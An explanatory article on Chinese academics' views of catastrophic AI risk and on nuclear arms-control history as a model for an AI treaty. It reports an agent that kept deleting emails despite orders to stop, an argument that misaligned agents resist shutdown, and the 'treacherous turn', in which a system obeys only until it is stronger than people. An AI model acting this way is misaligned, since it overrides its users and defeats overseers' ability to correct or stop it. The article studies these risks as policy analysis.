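# Chinese researchers on catastrophic AI risk, and the idea of an AI treaty modelled on nuclear arms control

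## The risks in question and the Chinese researchers who speak about them

On 29 April 2026 two Chinese academics, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, spoke by video link to a panel at the US Capitol on the existential risk of artificial intelligence (AI). Senator Bernie Sanders, who chaired the panel, said that one might have expected countries to regulate AI through an international treaty, as they did with nuclear weapons at the height of the Cold War, but that they had not (transcript in Pekingnology, *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*).

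Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, trace concern about such risks among technical experts in China to at least the late 2010s. These experts' views matter abroad because Chinese and American firms build most of the world's strongest AI systems, so a limit that left out either country would achieve little. The nuclear agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union are an obvious model for such a limit, since the two countries reached them while each regarded the other as its chief enemy.

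### The size of the harm and the power of the system

A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm, such as an AI-assisted attack that shuts down a country's power grid for weeks or a pandemic that begins with a pathogen AI helped to design. Existential risks are the most extreme catastrophic risks. They threaten human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a future in which people survive but never again decide anything that matters. A pandemic that killed fifty million people would be catastrophic but not existential, because humanity would recover. Chinese has separate adjectives for the two, *zainanxing* (catastrophic) and *shengcunxing* (literally "of survival"). Both appear in a statement from the February 2025 launch of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which China presents as its counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes.

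Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Chinese writers often call "strong AI", means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Many arguments about extinction concern superintelligence, since people would have little hope of outwitting such a system. But Zeng told the Senate panel that a catastrophe does not require superintelligence. He thinks people could already cause one by misjudging today's systems and crediting information processors with an understanding they lack.

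The word "superintelligence" gained a second meaning in Washington on 29 September 2026, when President Trump signed an order requiring federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The new term covers the same technologies that US law already classes as AI, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, and the president's science adviser has 60 days to propose a definition to be written into law. Private companies need not follow, but Meta has begun to, and Elon Musk uses the new term in his posts, according to The Korea Times' *Trump says anyone who does not call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026). An American official who offers talks on "super intelligence" may therefore mean any kind of AI, from customer-service chatbots to machines cleverer than any human, and Zeng's call to stop superintelligence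 would, in this official sense, be a call to stop all AI.

### Misuse, loss of control and military accident

People who speak about AI risk often treat three different dangers as one. In misuse, a person deliberately uses AI to do harm; the standard example is a terrorist group that gets help with a nerve agent. In a loss of control, people can no longer correct, stop or direct an AI system, whatever anyone intended. In a military accident, armed forces rely on an AI system that makes a mistake. For example, a warning system might misread a rocket test as an attack, and commanders might fire before anyone finds the error.

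David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, explained at the Senate panel how people could lose control of AI. AI companies are building agents, systems that act on their own over long periods, but have no reliable way to give them the goals they intend. An agent with a slightly wrong goal would have a reason to resist shutdown, because it could not pursue that goal once it was off. Krueger's small-scale example was an agent that a researcher at Meta had asked to tidy an inbox. It began deleting the emails and kept going despite repeated orders to stop.

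Zeng described the same danger from the human side. In his account, people keep control only if they keep the decision for themselves and can tell whether, when and how to step in. A system that processes information faster than people can follow takes away their chance to step in, even if nobody meant to hand over the decision.

Andrew Yao, China's most eminent computer scientist, warned of both misuse and loss of control at the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, saying he expected great destruction, whether from the nature of the computer or from malicious people. Zhang Bo, one of the founders of the AI field in China, distinguished deliberate abuse (*lanyong*) from accidents (*wuyong*) in 2022, according to Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* He wanted legal constraints and public scrutiny to deal with abuse, and rigorous evaluation, supervision from research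 through to use, and remedies prepared in advance to deal with accidents. This distinction can be lost in translation. The English version of CnAISDA's launch statement translates *wuyong* as "misuse", the word Logogram uses for deliberate abuse.

An agreement between states would have to do something different for each danger. Every government wants to keep dangerous tools from terrorists, and each can do much of that at home by controlling who gets access. To prevent a loss of control, states might have to limit what laboratories build, including those that work for the state. Rules against military accidents would apply to armed forces, which routinely hide their systems from foreigners. One event can also belong to two classes. For example, a criminal who releases an AI agent and cannot recall it has both misused AI and lost control of it.

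Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found growing concern in an official Chinese standards roadmap about both loss of control and abuse of open-source models, which anyone can download and alter.

### Treaties, red lines and confidence-building measures

In arms control, states that remain rivals agree to limit their weapons or how they use them. Its strongest form is a treaty, which is binding under international law. Under the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, for example, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain gave up nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. A treaty raises the problem of verification, or how each party checks that the others comply.

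A red line is a specific AI behaviour or use that all parties agree must never occur. Xi Jinping and Joe Biden drew one in November 2024, when they agreed that AI should not have control of nuclear weapons. States can write a red line into a treaty, but Xi and Biden did not, and they created no way to check that either side complies. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), counts this agreement among the signs that Beijing is willing to cooperate. MIRI is a US group that campaigns against building superintelligence, and its memo collects only the encouraging evidence.

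A confidence-building measure lowers the chance that one side misreads the other, without limiting what either side builds. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, let the two leaders question each other before acting on a guess, though it removed no missiles. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, recalls a related Cold War practice, in which the United States shared technology for preventing accidental nuclear detonations with the Soviet Union. A state is better off when its enemy's warheads do not explode by mistake. Sheehan adds that, as of 2024, no comparable technology existed for AI.

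### The researchers and their posts

The Chinese academics in this debate hold posts at universities, the Chinese Academy of Sciences or state-backed research institutes. Their training differs widely, and nearly all of them also have roles outside academia.

Yao is the most influential of the natural scientists. He spent thirty years at leading US universities, where his work won him the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. In 2004 he returned to China to join Tsinghua University in Beijing, where he created the Yao Class, a highly selective programme whose graduates have founded leading AI start-ups. Xi has praised him in a public letter. Yao is also a main convener of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), where Chinese and Western scientists have met since 2023 and signed joint statements.

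Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the internet company Baidu, is the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. He and Yao served as senior advisers to the international scientific report on AI safety that the British government commissioned. Zeng Yi is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who works on brain-inspired AI and on AI ethics and safety. He directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which appears to test Chinese models, and he belongs to the national expert committee on AI governance. He has also sat on the United Nations' advisory body on AI and briefed the Security Council.

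Xue Lan, a scholar of science and technology policy, chairs the national committee to which Zeng belongs, so both Chinese speakers on Sanders's panel sat on the same advisory body to the Chinese state. He also heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, is an outside adviser to the State Council (China's cabinet), and is dean of Schwarzman College, whose master's programme draws about 80 percent of its students from abroad. Xiao Qian, another policy scholar, is deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. She argued in April 2025 that the United States and China should build trust to deal with the existential risks of AI.

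Fu Ying, who leads that centre, is a career diplomat who rose to vice minister of foreign affairs. The centre has long held talks on AI and national security with US think tanks. Diplomats call such meetings track 2 dialogues because the experts who attend do not officially represent their governments. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University in Shanghai approaches AI as a scholar of international security.

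Five of these seven people are based at Tsinghua: Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue, Xiao and Fu. Because they belong to one circle of colleagues, their agreement is weaker evidence of a national opinion than agreement among people at five unconnected institutions would be.

### Access to officials, and limits on speech

Chinese academics have a route into government that many of their American colleagues lack. Sheehan observes that technology executives often dominate the debate on AI policy in the United States, while in China academics fill the advisory bodies and business leaders are less inclined to argue in public. Singer and colleagues call academics main conduits for policy ideas. In 2021, for example, Xue's committee published a set of ethical norms that called for AI to remain always under human control. Two years later Xi put forward a Global AI Governance Initiative with nearly the same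 words, though the match does not prove that the professors persuaded him.

The same closeness also limits what researchers say. University presidents are generally Communist Party officials, and universities align their research priorities with national goals. According to Logogram, experienced figures will generally not voice beliefs that conflict with party guidelines, and a prominent person may sometimes repeat a message on instruction. Experts have considerable room to say what they think where the leadership has not yet settled its view.

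The date and content of a statement therefore matter. In July 2026 Xi himself spoke of the need "to forestall loss of control", so a professor who has given the same warning since then runs little risk. A call to stop developing superintelligence is bolder. Chinese policy advisers often invoke an old party saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security, and a halt is hard to reconcile with that.

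Some foreign readers suspect that the warnings are a show for outsiders. Logogram finds this unlikely because most of the statements it collects were made in Chinese, many in speeches to audiences in China, and were not promoted abroad. It takes more seriously the possibility that some experts want to be counted among the world's far-sighted scientists, especially those who came to the subject recently and have said little of substance. Money can also play a part. Zhang Bo, for example, is chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells protection for AI systems.

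The last difficulty is that Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, which in English mean roughly protection against accidents and protection against enemies. In official documents, *anquan* can also cover political control of what a chatbot tells its users. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) gives reasons to be suspicious of the term. In March 2025, China's internet regulator issued standards that require developers to test their models for 31 *anquan* risks, using at least 2,000 questions that they update monthly. The first risk on the list is violation of "core socialist values".

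But the word does not always have that meaning. In July 2024 the party leadership called for a system to oversee AI *anquan*. The call appeared alongside food safety, biosafety and disaster relief, while online content was covered in a separate section. Sheehan concludes from this that the leaders meant large-scale threats to the public. Chinese testing bodies work on both kinds of problem, so when one of them reports that a model has passed its *anquan* tests, this may mean that the model refuses to help with dangerous chemicals, or that its answers do not harm China's image.

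## 1963 to 1996: the nuclear agreements and China's part in them

The first plan to control nuclear weapons failed. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with the bomb, proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have run all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz (2025) reviews in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, conclude that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The two countries reached their first nuclear agreements only in 1963, within a year of the Cuban missile crisis.

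### Agreements without inspectors, 1963 to 1972

During the Cuban missile crisis, formal messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive. In June 1963 the American and Soviet governments agreed to set up a hotline, which needed no verification. They chose a teleprinter link because they thought written text left less room for misunderstanding than a telephone call.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty followed in August 1963. It left out underground tests because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections. A test in the atmosphere leaves radioactive dust that drifts across borders, where aircraft can collect it, so each country could detect the other's tests without entering its territory. A small underground explosion, however, looks much like an earthquake on a seismograph. American negotiators wanted seven inspections a year to settle doubtful cases, while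 Soviet leaders, who regarded inspectors as spies, offered three. Both countries carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 was instead meant to stop more countries from getting the bomb. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. These states may keep their weapons but must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons but keep the right to civilian nuclear power.

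The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna checks that promise through a system called safeguards. Each country declares its uranium and plutonium. Inspectors compare the declarations with what they measure on site, and leave seals and cameras behind. The agency aims to notice if about eight kilograms of plutonium go missing, roughly enough for one bomb. The system's weak point is material that a government never declares. In the 1980s Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors visited its declared sites.

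The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced the first limits on the superpowers' own missiles in May 1972. An interim agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers, with land-based launchers held at 1,054 for the United States and about 1,600 for the Soviet Union. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each side only two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, with 100 interceptors at each, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site. The two sides limited defensive weapons because a country with a good missile defense might think it could strike first and survive the retaliation, and its rival would then build more missiles to get through.

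Satellites made it possible to check these limits. A missile silo is a large hole that takes many months to dig, and a satellite can photograph it. Diplomats called satellites and other remote sensors "national technical means". According to the Los Angeles Times' *To Catch a Treaty Cheater*, the SALT agreements barred each side from interfering with the other's national technical means or hiding banned activity from them. The two governments could discuss questions about a photograph in a standing commission. Gerard Smith, who negotiated the ABM Treaty, said he would choose satellites over on-site inspection because he thought inspections could produce ambiguous findings.

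But satellites could not show how many warheads were inside a missile, and SALT I did not limit them. Both countries fitted several warheads to each missile, and their arsenals kept growing under the freeze.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement, also of May 1972, was meant to prevent accidents. American and Soviet warships had been shadowing each other at close range, and in 1967 a US destroyer collided with Soviet ships on two successive days. The agreement required captains to keep clear of each other and not to aim guns or missile launchers at passing ships. Officers from the two navies meet each year to review complaints, but there are no inspectors.

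### The missiles that both sides destroyed

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 went much further. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them. The Soviet Union had more to destroy, so it eliminated 1,846 missiles while the United States eliminated 846, according to Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*.

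The United States had asked for on-site inspection for more than thirty years before the Soviet Union accepted it in principle in 1986, according to *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan 1993), the US inspection agency's official history. In 1987, the states in an earlier European agreement on military exercises carried out five inspections in total, while the INF Treaty entitled the two superpowers to more than 340 in its first year. American teams could visit 130 sites in the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia and East Germany, and Soviet teams could visit 31 in the United States and western Europe. The US government expected to need up to 400 staff and more than $120 million a year.

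Both sides first exchanged lists of every missile and its location, and inspectors then counted the missiles. They watched the missiles being destroyed and returned to confirm that the bases had closed. After that, each side could make short-notice visits: 20 a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, according to the treaty text in the U.S. Department of State's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*.

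The ban had no end date, but the inspections stopped after 13 years, in 2001. When the United States later accused Russia of building a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied, inspectors no longer had the right to check. The United States left the treaty in August 2019.

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) of July 1991 applied similar methods to long-range weapons. It limited each side to 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads. Its inspection rules, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, let inspectors confirm a missile's type by looking at it and measuring it at points their escort chose.

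### Telling an SS-20 from an SS-25

The hardest verification problem under the INF Treaty concerned two Soviet missiles. The treaty banned the SS-20, which carried three warheads about 5,000 kilometres, but permitted the SS-25, which carried one warhead about 10,500 kilometres, beyond the banned range. The Soviet Union assembled both at one factory in the closed city of Votkinsk and intended to keep making the SS-25 there. It also planned to turn some SS-20 bases into SS-25 bases.

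According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, the SS-20 and SS-25 missiles had physically similar first stages and travelled in similar canisters on similar railcars. But the SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, and their second stages measured 2.87 and 3.07 metres respectively. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) therefore slightly overstates the similarity when it calls the missiles externally identical. The canister hid the differences, so the Americans feared that the Soviet Union could keep a secret stock of SS-20s inside SS-25 canisters.

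The treaty let the United States station up to 30 inspectors at the factory gates day and night. They could patrol the perimeter but not go inside. Whenever a railcar large and heavy enough to hold a banned missile came out, they could weigh and measure it, and scan it with an X-ray machine called CargoScan to find the missile's length and diameter. Eight times a year they could also pick a missile and have its canister opened. If one missile in ten were a disguised SS-20, eight random openings would have a 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57 percent, chance of finding at least one. Sixteen openings over two years would raise this to about 81 percent, and the scanner was meant to catch any the openings missed.

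The bases needed another method, because SS-25s already in the field had not all gone through the scanner. The negotiators chose to measure neutrons from the warheads, since the SS-20's three warheads produce a different pattern from the SS-25's one. In the summer of 1989 an American team took reference readings from SS-20s and SS-25s at two Soviet bases, and their Soviet escorts confirmed the results. From then on, inspectors at a converted base could hold a detector against the outside of each canister, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*. If the reading was within 50 percent of the reference, the missile passed. If not, the Soviet side had to open the canister. The inspectors could also have one canister opened at random, regardless of the readings.

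*Radiation detection in treaty verification*, a conference paper from Sandia National Laboratories, notes that this was the only check in the treaty that dealt with the nuclear parts of the weapons. The detector only had to show whether the canister held one warhead or three, and Soviet escorts watched every measurement.

Bases that had never held SS-20s got a simpler check. Up to six times a year, either side could ask the other to open the roofs of the missile shelters at one base and move the missiles into the open, where a satellite could photograph them. The host had to do this within six hours and leave everything in view until twelve hours after the request.

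The system nearly broke down once. In March 1990 Soviet officials refused to let the Americans scan a missile at Votkinsk, saying the two sides had not agreed on rules for X-ray safety and data storage. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the railcar stood under American watch for eight days before the Soviets removed it, and two more then left without a scan. The inspectors used their right to have the first canister opened, and the US secretary of state protested to his Soviet counterpart. Experts from both capitals spent five days at the factory working out new procedures, and the scanner was running by the end of the month. A determined cheat could have exploited such a gap, but the inspectors had a second way to check, and each government knew whom to complain to.

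### China outside the treaties

In 1963 China was about a year from testing its first nuclear bomb. Mao had decided to build nuclear weapons in 1955, after American officials had hinted at using them against China during the Korean War and again in a crisis over islands near Taiwan. China therefore opposed the test ban, which it called a fraud by three powers that had finished their own atmospheric testing and wanted to keep others from starting. It proposed instead a world conference to abolish nuclear weapons. China's suspicion had some basis, since Kennedy had told his negotiator in Moscow to find out whether Khrushchev would help stop the Chinese programme. Khrushchev showed no interest.

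China exploded its first bomb in October 1964 and promised the same day never to be the first to use nuclear weapons. It kept testing in the atmosphere until 1980. It rejected the NPT as discriminatory, even though the treaty would have recognised it as one of the five nuclear-weapon states.

China had two main reasons for staying out of the US-Soviet missile treaties. The first was the size of its arsenal. In the 1980s China probably had a few hundred warheads, the United States more than 20,000 and the Soviet Union about 40,000. An equal percentage cut would have left China with very little, and an equal ceiling at the superpowers' level would not have constrained it. In 1982 China told the United Nations that it would join in once the two superpowers had stopped testing and producing nuclear weapons and cut their arsenals by half.

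China's other reason was secrecy. A country with thousands of warheads can tell its rival where they are and still expect enough to survive an attack. China had few missiles, and they were safe only as long as nobody knew exactly where they were. The lists and site visits that reassured Washington and Moscow would have revealed those locations to an attacker.

China also benefited from the INF Treaty without signing it. SS-20s based in the eastern Soviet Union could reach most of Asia, and the treaty required the Soviet Union to destroy them along with those in Europe. China gave up nothing in return and later built a large force of missiles in the banned range. The Trump administration cited this force as a further reason for leaving the treaty.

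### Joining the IAEA, the NPT and the test ban

China's attitude changed when Deng Xiaoping opened the economy. China wanted foreign nuclear power stations, and suppliers wanted assurances that their technology would not be used to make bombs. China joined the IAEA in 1984 and the NPT in March 1992. By then it was trying to repair its standing after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, and France, the other recognised nuclear power outside the treaty, was also about to join. As a recognised nuclear-weapon state, China did not have to give up any weapons.

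The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 went further than earlier agreements by banning underground nuclear explosions as well. China had carried out 45 tests and the United States more than 1,000, so a halt would leave China with far less data for designing new warheads. China kept testing during the negotiations. It also sought an exception for peaceful nuclear explosions, such as those for digging canals, and tried to make it hard for other countries to demand an inspection when they suspected a violation. It gave up the exception but won a rule that at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council must vote for an inspection. China held its last announced test on 29 July 1996 and signed the treaty in September, on the same day as the United States.

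Neither country has ratified the treaty, and it has never entered into force. Even so, a worldwide network of sensors monitors for explosions and samples the air for radioactive traces.

The test ban is the clearest case of China accepting a limit that required it to give something up. The treaty applied the same rule to every member, and China accepted it after finishing the tests it thought it needed most.

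### How scientists learned to talk about arms control

Much of the technical groundwork for these agreements came from meetings of scientists. The best known are the Pugwash conferences, named after the Canadian village where 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War first met in 1957. At a Pugwash meeting in 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed placing sealed automatic seismographs on each other's territory to detect underground tests. Khrushchev took up the idea in his letters to Kennedy, though the two could not agree on the details.

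American physicists also spent years telling Soviet colleagues that missile defences would speed up the arms race. In 1967 the Soviet premier still rejected this argument in front of President Johnson, but five years later his government signed the ABM Treaty. It is hard to say how much the scientists influenced that change, because cost and doubts about whether the defences would work also mattered.

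The physicist Zhou Peiyuan represented China at the 1957 Pugwash meeting. Chinese scientists then stayed away for most of the next 25 years, as China broke with the Soviet Union and went through the Cultural Revolution. They returned in 1985. In 1988 a group that included Chinese weapons scientists began regular talks with a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, which had been meeting Soviet scientists since 1981.

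These contacts gave China a generation of specialists. Li Bin, for example, trained as a physicist in China's nuclear weapons complex, did research on arms control at Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the mid-1990s, and then joined the Chinese delegation to the test-ban negotiations. He later taught at Tsinghua. The talks also exposed language problems like the one with *anquan*. The usual Chinese word for deterrence, *weishe*, also suggests intimidation, so an American who praised deterrence could seem to be praising threats. In 2008 experts from the two academies published a glossary of about 1,000 nuclear terms in both languages.

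American and Chinese weapons laboratories began working together in the mid-1990s on subjects such as guarding nuclear material. They stopped in 1999, after a US congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs. In another study that Hatz reviews, Ding finds that cooperation on complex nuclear safety technology requires a lot of trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive information.

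### Why the rivals could agree

Four conditions recur in this history, though none of them guaranteed an agreement.

Rough parity between the superpowers mattered most for treaties that limited the number of weapons. The State Department dates parity to the mid-1970s. In 1963 the United States was still far ahead, and that year's agreements did not stop the Soviet Union from catching up. The two countries agreed to ceilings on missiles when the Soviet Union had nearly done so. A weaker country has little reason to sign a treaty that locks in its inferiority. Moscow had this objection to the Baruch Plan, and China later had it to joining the superpowers' treaties. Boudreaux and colleagues similarly argue that the NPT became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading.

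Satellites let each side check the other without asking permission, and this shaped what the treaties covered. Negotiators limited silos in 1972 because each side could count them from space. Mobile missiles such as the SS-20 were harder to follow by satellite, and only on-site inspection made a ban on them credible. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains that states care so much about verification because a state that holds back while its rival secretly does not may end up at a strategic disadvantage.

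Baker and colleagues also cite the Cuban missile crisis as evidence that a serious scare can make rivals cooperate quickly. But scares do not always have that effect. American nuclear threats in the 1950s persuaded China to build a bomb, and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 ended any chance that the US Senate would approve SALT II. During the Cuban crisis both leaders feared the same war, while in the other two cases one side mainly saw the other as an aggressor.

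Contacts between experts gave officials ideas they could use when the politics allowed. These contacts could not make governments willing to agree, as the long gap between the first proposals for inspection and the INF Treaty shows. Whether conditions are similar for AI is a separate dispute, which began in earnest in 2023.

### US-Russian arms control in 2026

Little of this structure remains. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads and 18 inspections a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020. Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023, the year after he launched the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What’s Next?*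 (2026) pointed out that month that, for the first time in decades, neither arsenal was under a binding limit and the two countries were not negotiating one.

President Trump wants a new treaty that includes China. An attempt to bring China in failed in 2020, and US-Chinese talks on nuclear weapons in November 2023 led to no regular dialogue, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. China still argues that its arsenal is too small for it to join. Kommersant's *Three in Mind* gives a Stockholm research institute's figures of 4,400 usable warheads for Russia, 3,700 for the United States and 620 for China. The gap is much narrower than in the 1980s, and China is narrowing it further by building more warheads.

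On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The next day the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there was no basis yet for formal disarmament talks, either between Russia and the United States or among all three countries, according to Vedomosti's *Ryabkov: No Grounds for Nuclear Talks* (2026).

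The confidence-building measures have lasted better than the arms limits. Washington and Moscow still carry out many of the measures they agreed during the Cold War, including advance notice of missile launches, but China has almost no such arrangements with the United States. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* therefore suggests a three-way agreement on launch notices as a realistic first step. China has resisted signing one, but it warned the United States and other countries before test launches into the Pacific in 2024 and 2026.

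## 2016 to 2022: the first Chinese arguments about uncontrollable AI

In May 2017 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie 3–0 at Go, a board game played in China for more than two thousand years. That summer, at a round table in the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Bao, the Fudan University sociologist Yu Hai said the defeat had made many people worry about human dignity.

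The idea that machines might escape control had reached Chinese readers before 2016, partly in translation. In February 2015 a translated American blog post about superintelligence spread widely on the messaging service WeChat. In *Singularity Theory*, a column for Chinese computer scientists, Wang (2015) complained that the post mixed speculation with hand-drawn charts not based on real data. Over the next few years several Chinese scholars took up the question themselves.

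### The national plan of 2017

In July 2017 the State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Most of the plan concerns research, industry and talent. Its passages on risk are short and mention lost jobs, invasions of privacy, and challenges to law, social stability and international norms. In them, the State Council calls for safe, reliable and controllable AI.

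One line goes further and calls for research with other countries on "robot alienation" (*jiqiren yihua*). Chinese Marxists use *yihua* to describe people's creations coming to dominate them, so the drafters may have meant a loss of control, but they did not explain the term. The plan does not discuss human extinction.

The plan also called for China to have its first AI laws and ethical norms, and an initial ability to assess and control AI security, by 2025, with a fuller system by 2030. Jeffrey Ding, then a graduate student at Oxford, noted in the Future of Humanity Institute's *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018) that the plan gave no further details. In the Future of Life Institute interview *China's AI Superpower Dream with Jeffrey Ding*, he said Chinese regulators had let mobile payment companies grow very large before drafting rules for them. He thought China's approach to AI at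 the time was similarly hands-off, and closer to America's than to Europe's.

### Zhou Zhihua and Huang Tiejun on whether to build strong AI

Zhou Zhihua, a leading machine-learning researcher at Nanjing University, published a two-page essay on strong AI in the China Computer Federation's magazine in January 2018. He used the term to mean a machine with a mind and will of its own that matched or surpassed people in every respect.

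He argued that recent progress had all come from weak AI, meaning tools for particular tasks, and that mainstream researchers were not trying to build anything else. He also argued that people had no good reason to think they could control a strong AI, or that it would be content to serve them. He concluded that researchers should not pursue strong AI even if it was possible. Gao Wen, Huang Tiejun and colleagues sum up his position similarly in *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2021).

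If useful tools and strong AI come from separate lines of research, as Zhou's first premise holds, a country can follow his advice to give up strong AI and still have better medical scans and translation software. That premise is much harder to defend in 2026, when companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek say they are working towards AGI and sell the systems they build along the way.

Huang Tiejun of Peking University replied in the magazine's next issue that humanity could not settle for weak AI, that nobody could stop the evolution of intelligence, and that science still had to solve ultimate questions such as how the brain produces consciousness. According to Logogram, he had already written in 2015 that nothing fundamental prevented people from building a "superbrain", and that it might be less narrow-minded than humanity. But he admitted that he might be too optimistic and that nobody knew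 whether people would meet angels or devils.

Huang's claim that nobody can stop this development exposes a gap in Zhou's advice, though it does not show that the development is good. Zhou appealed to the conscience of individual researchers, but if one laboratory holds back and its rivals do not, strong AI arrives anyway. In two pages, Zhou did not propose a way to get everyone to hold back at once, which would be the purpose of a treaty.

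### Zhao Tingyang's three conditions

Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, published a long essay on AI in 2018. Ding, in *The Bostrom of China*, summarised it for English readers and compared Zhao to Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) had made the subject widely known. In the near term, Zhao worried about unemployment, people's growing estrangement from one another, AI weapons, and the choices a self-driving car must make in an accident. His distant worry was superintelligence, which he regarded as an existential risk.

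Zhao had in mind a self-aware machine. In a 2022 book, he placed such a machine beyond general AI and called its arrival an "ontological revolution", according to Zhou Xuejian's review of *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence*. He meant that a new kind of being would exist, and people would no longer be the only ones who could decide what the world should be like.

In the 2018 essay, Zhao set out three conditions for safety. The first was almost unlimited energy, for example from very efficient solar power, so that people and machines would not fight over resources. The second was a kind of bomb inside the system that would destroy it if it tried to change its own programming. The third was a world order modelled on *tianxia* ("all under heaven"), an ancient Chinese idea that Zhao had spent years reviving, in which every country belongs to one system with no outsiders.

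None of these conditions would be enough alone. Plentiful energy removes one cause of conflict, but a machine could still resist people who wanted to switch it off. The bomb would have to work against a machine cleverer than the bomb's designers, and that machine could persuade a person to disarm the bomb without changing its own program. The third condition, *tianxia*, would require far more than arms control does, because enmity between states would have to end.

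### The Beijing AI Principles

In May 2019 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed research body, published the Beijing AI Principles with Peking University, Tsinghua, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry alliance. Zeng Yi led the drafting. The 15 principles cover research, use and governance. Most resemble Western codes from the same years, calling for fairness, privacy and transparency.

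The last principle, on long-term planning, encourages continuous research on the potential risks of AGI and superintelligence. It was unusual for a text backed by so many Chinese institutions to mention superintelligence. Another principle is international cooperation to avoid a "malicious AI race". But the principles were not binding, created no body to check compliance, and proposed no limit on what laboratories could build. Zeng later went much further. MIRI quotes him telling the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction in the short term as well as the long term.

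### The engineering academy's article of 2021

The most detailed Chinese paper on the subject in this period appeared in June 2021 in the journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, as part of a project to advise the academy on AI strategy. It listed what could go wrong with strong AI. Its seven authors included Huang, who had told Zhou that strong AI was unstoppable, and Gao Wen, a computer scientist who had lectured the party's Politburo on AI in 2018.

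Gao, Huang and colleagues trace the risk to three sources:

- **Models that nobody can interpret.** If a machine diagnoses a patient and doctors cannot find out which symptoms it relied on, they can judge its reliability only from statistics. They also cannot tell whether someone has tampered with it.
- **Unreliable algorithms and hardware.** A European rocket once failed because a number in its software was too large for the space the hardware allowed. A system can also break down when an assumption behind it stops being true, as in Wall Street's "flash crash".
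- **Autonomous consciousness that nobody can control.** People can control the first version of a machine, but if it designs the rules for its own further development, each version may improve the next faster, until people can no longer understand it.

They then propose to assess a system's capability, motives and behaviour. Behaviour is the hardest to assess, because a system has to obey while it is weak but may stop once it surpasses people, a change Bostrom had called a "treacherous turn". Good behaviour in early tests therefore does not prove that a system will be reliable later. This is also a problem for any agreement between states that relies on testing models, since inspectors could observe only how a model behaves during the test.

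The article divides its countermeasures between research and use. During research, scientists should find ways to interpret models, perhaps by imitating the human brain, and should write explicit rules for each action a system may take. A separate monitor, based on the "trusted computing" methods that protect computers against malicious code, should watch the system's actions over time and interrupt it when it departs from the right values. The article also recommends common standards for model design, training methods, data and safety.

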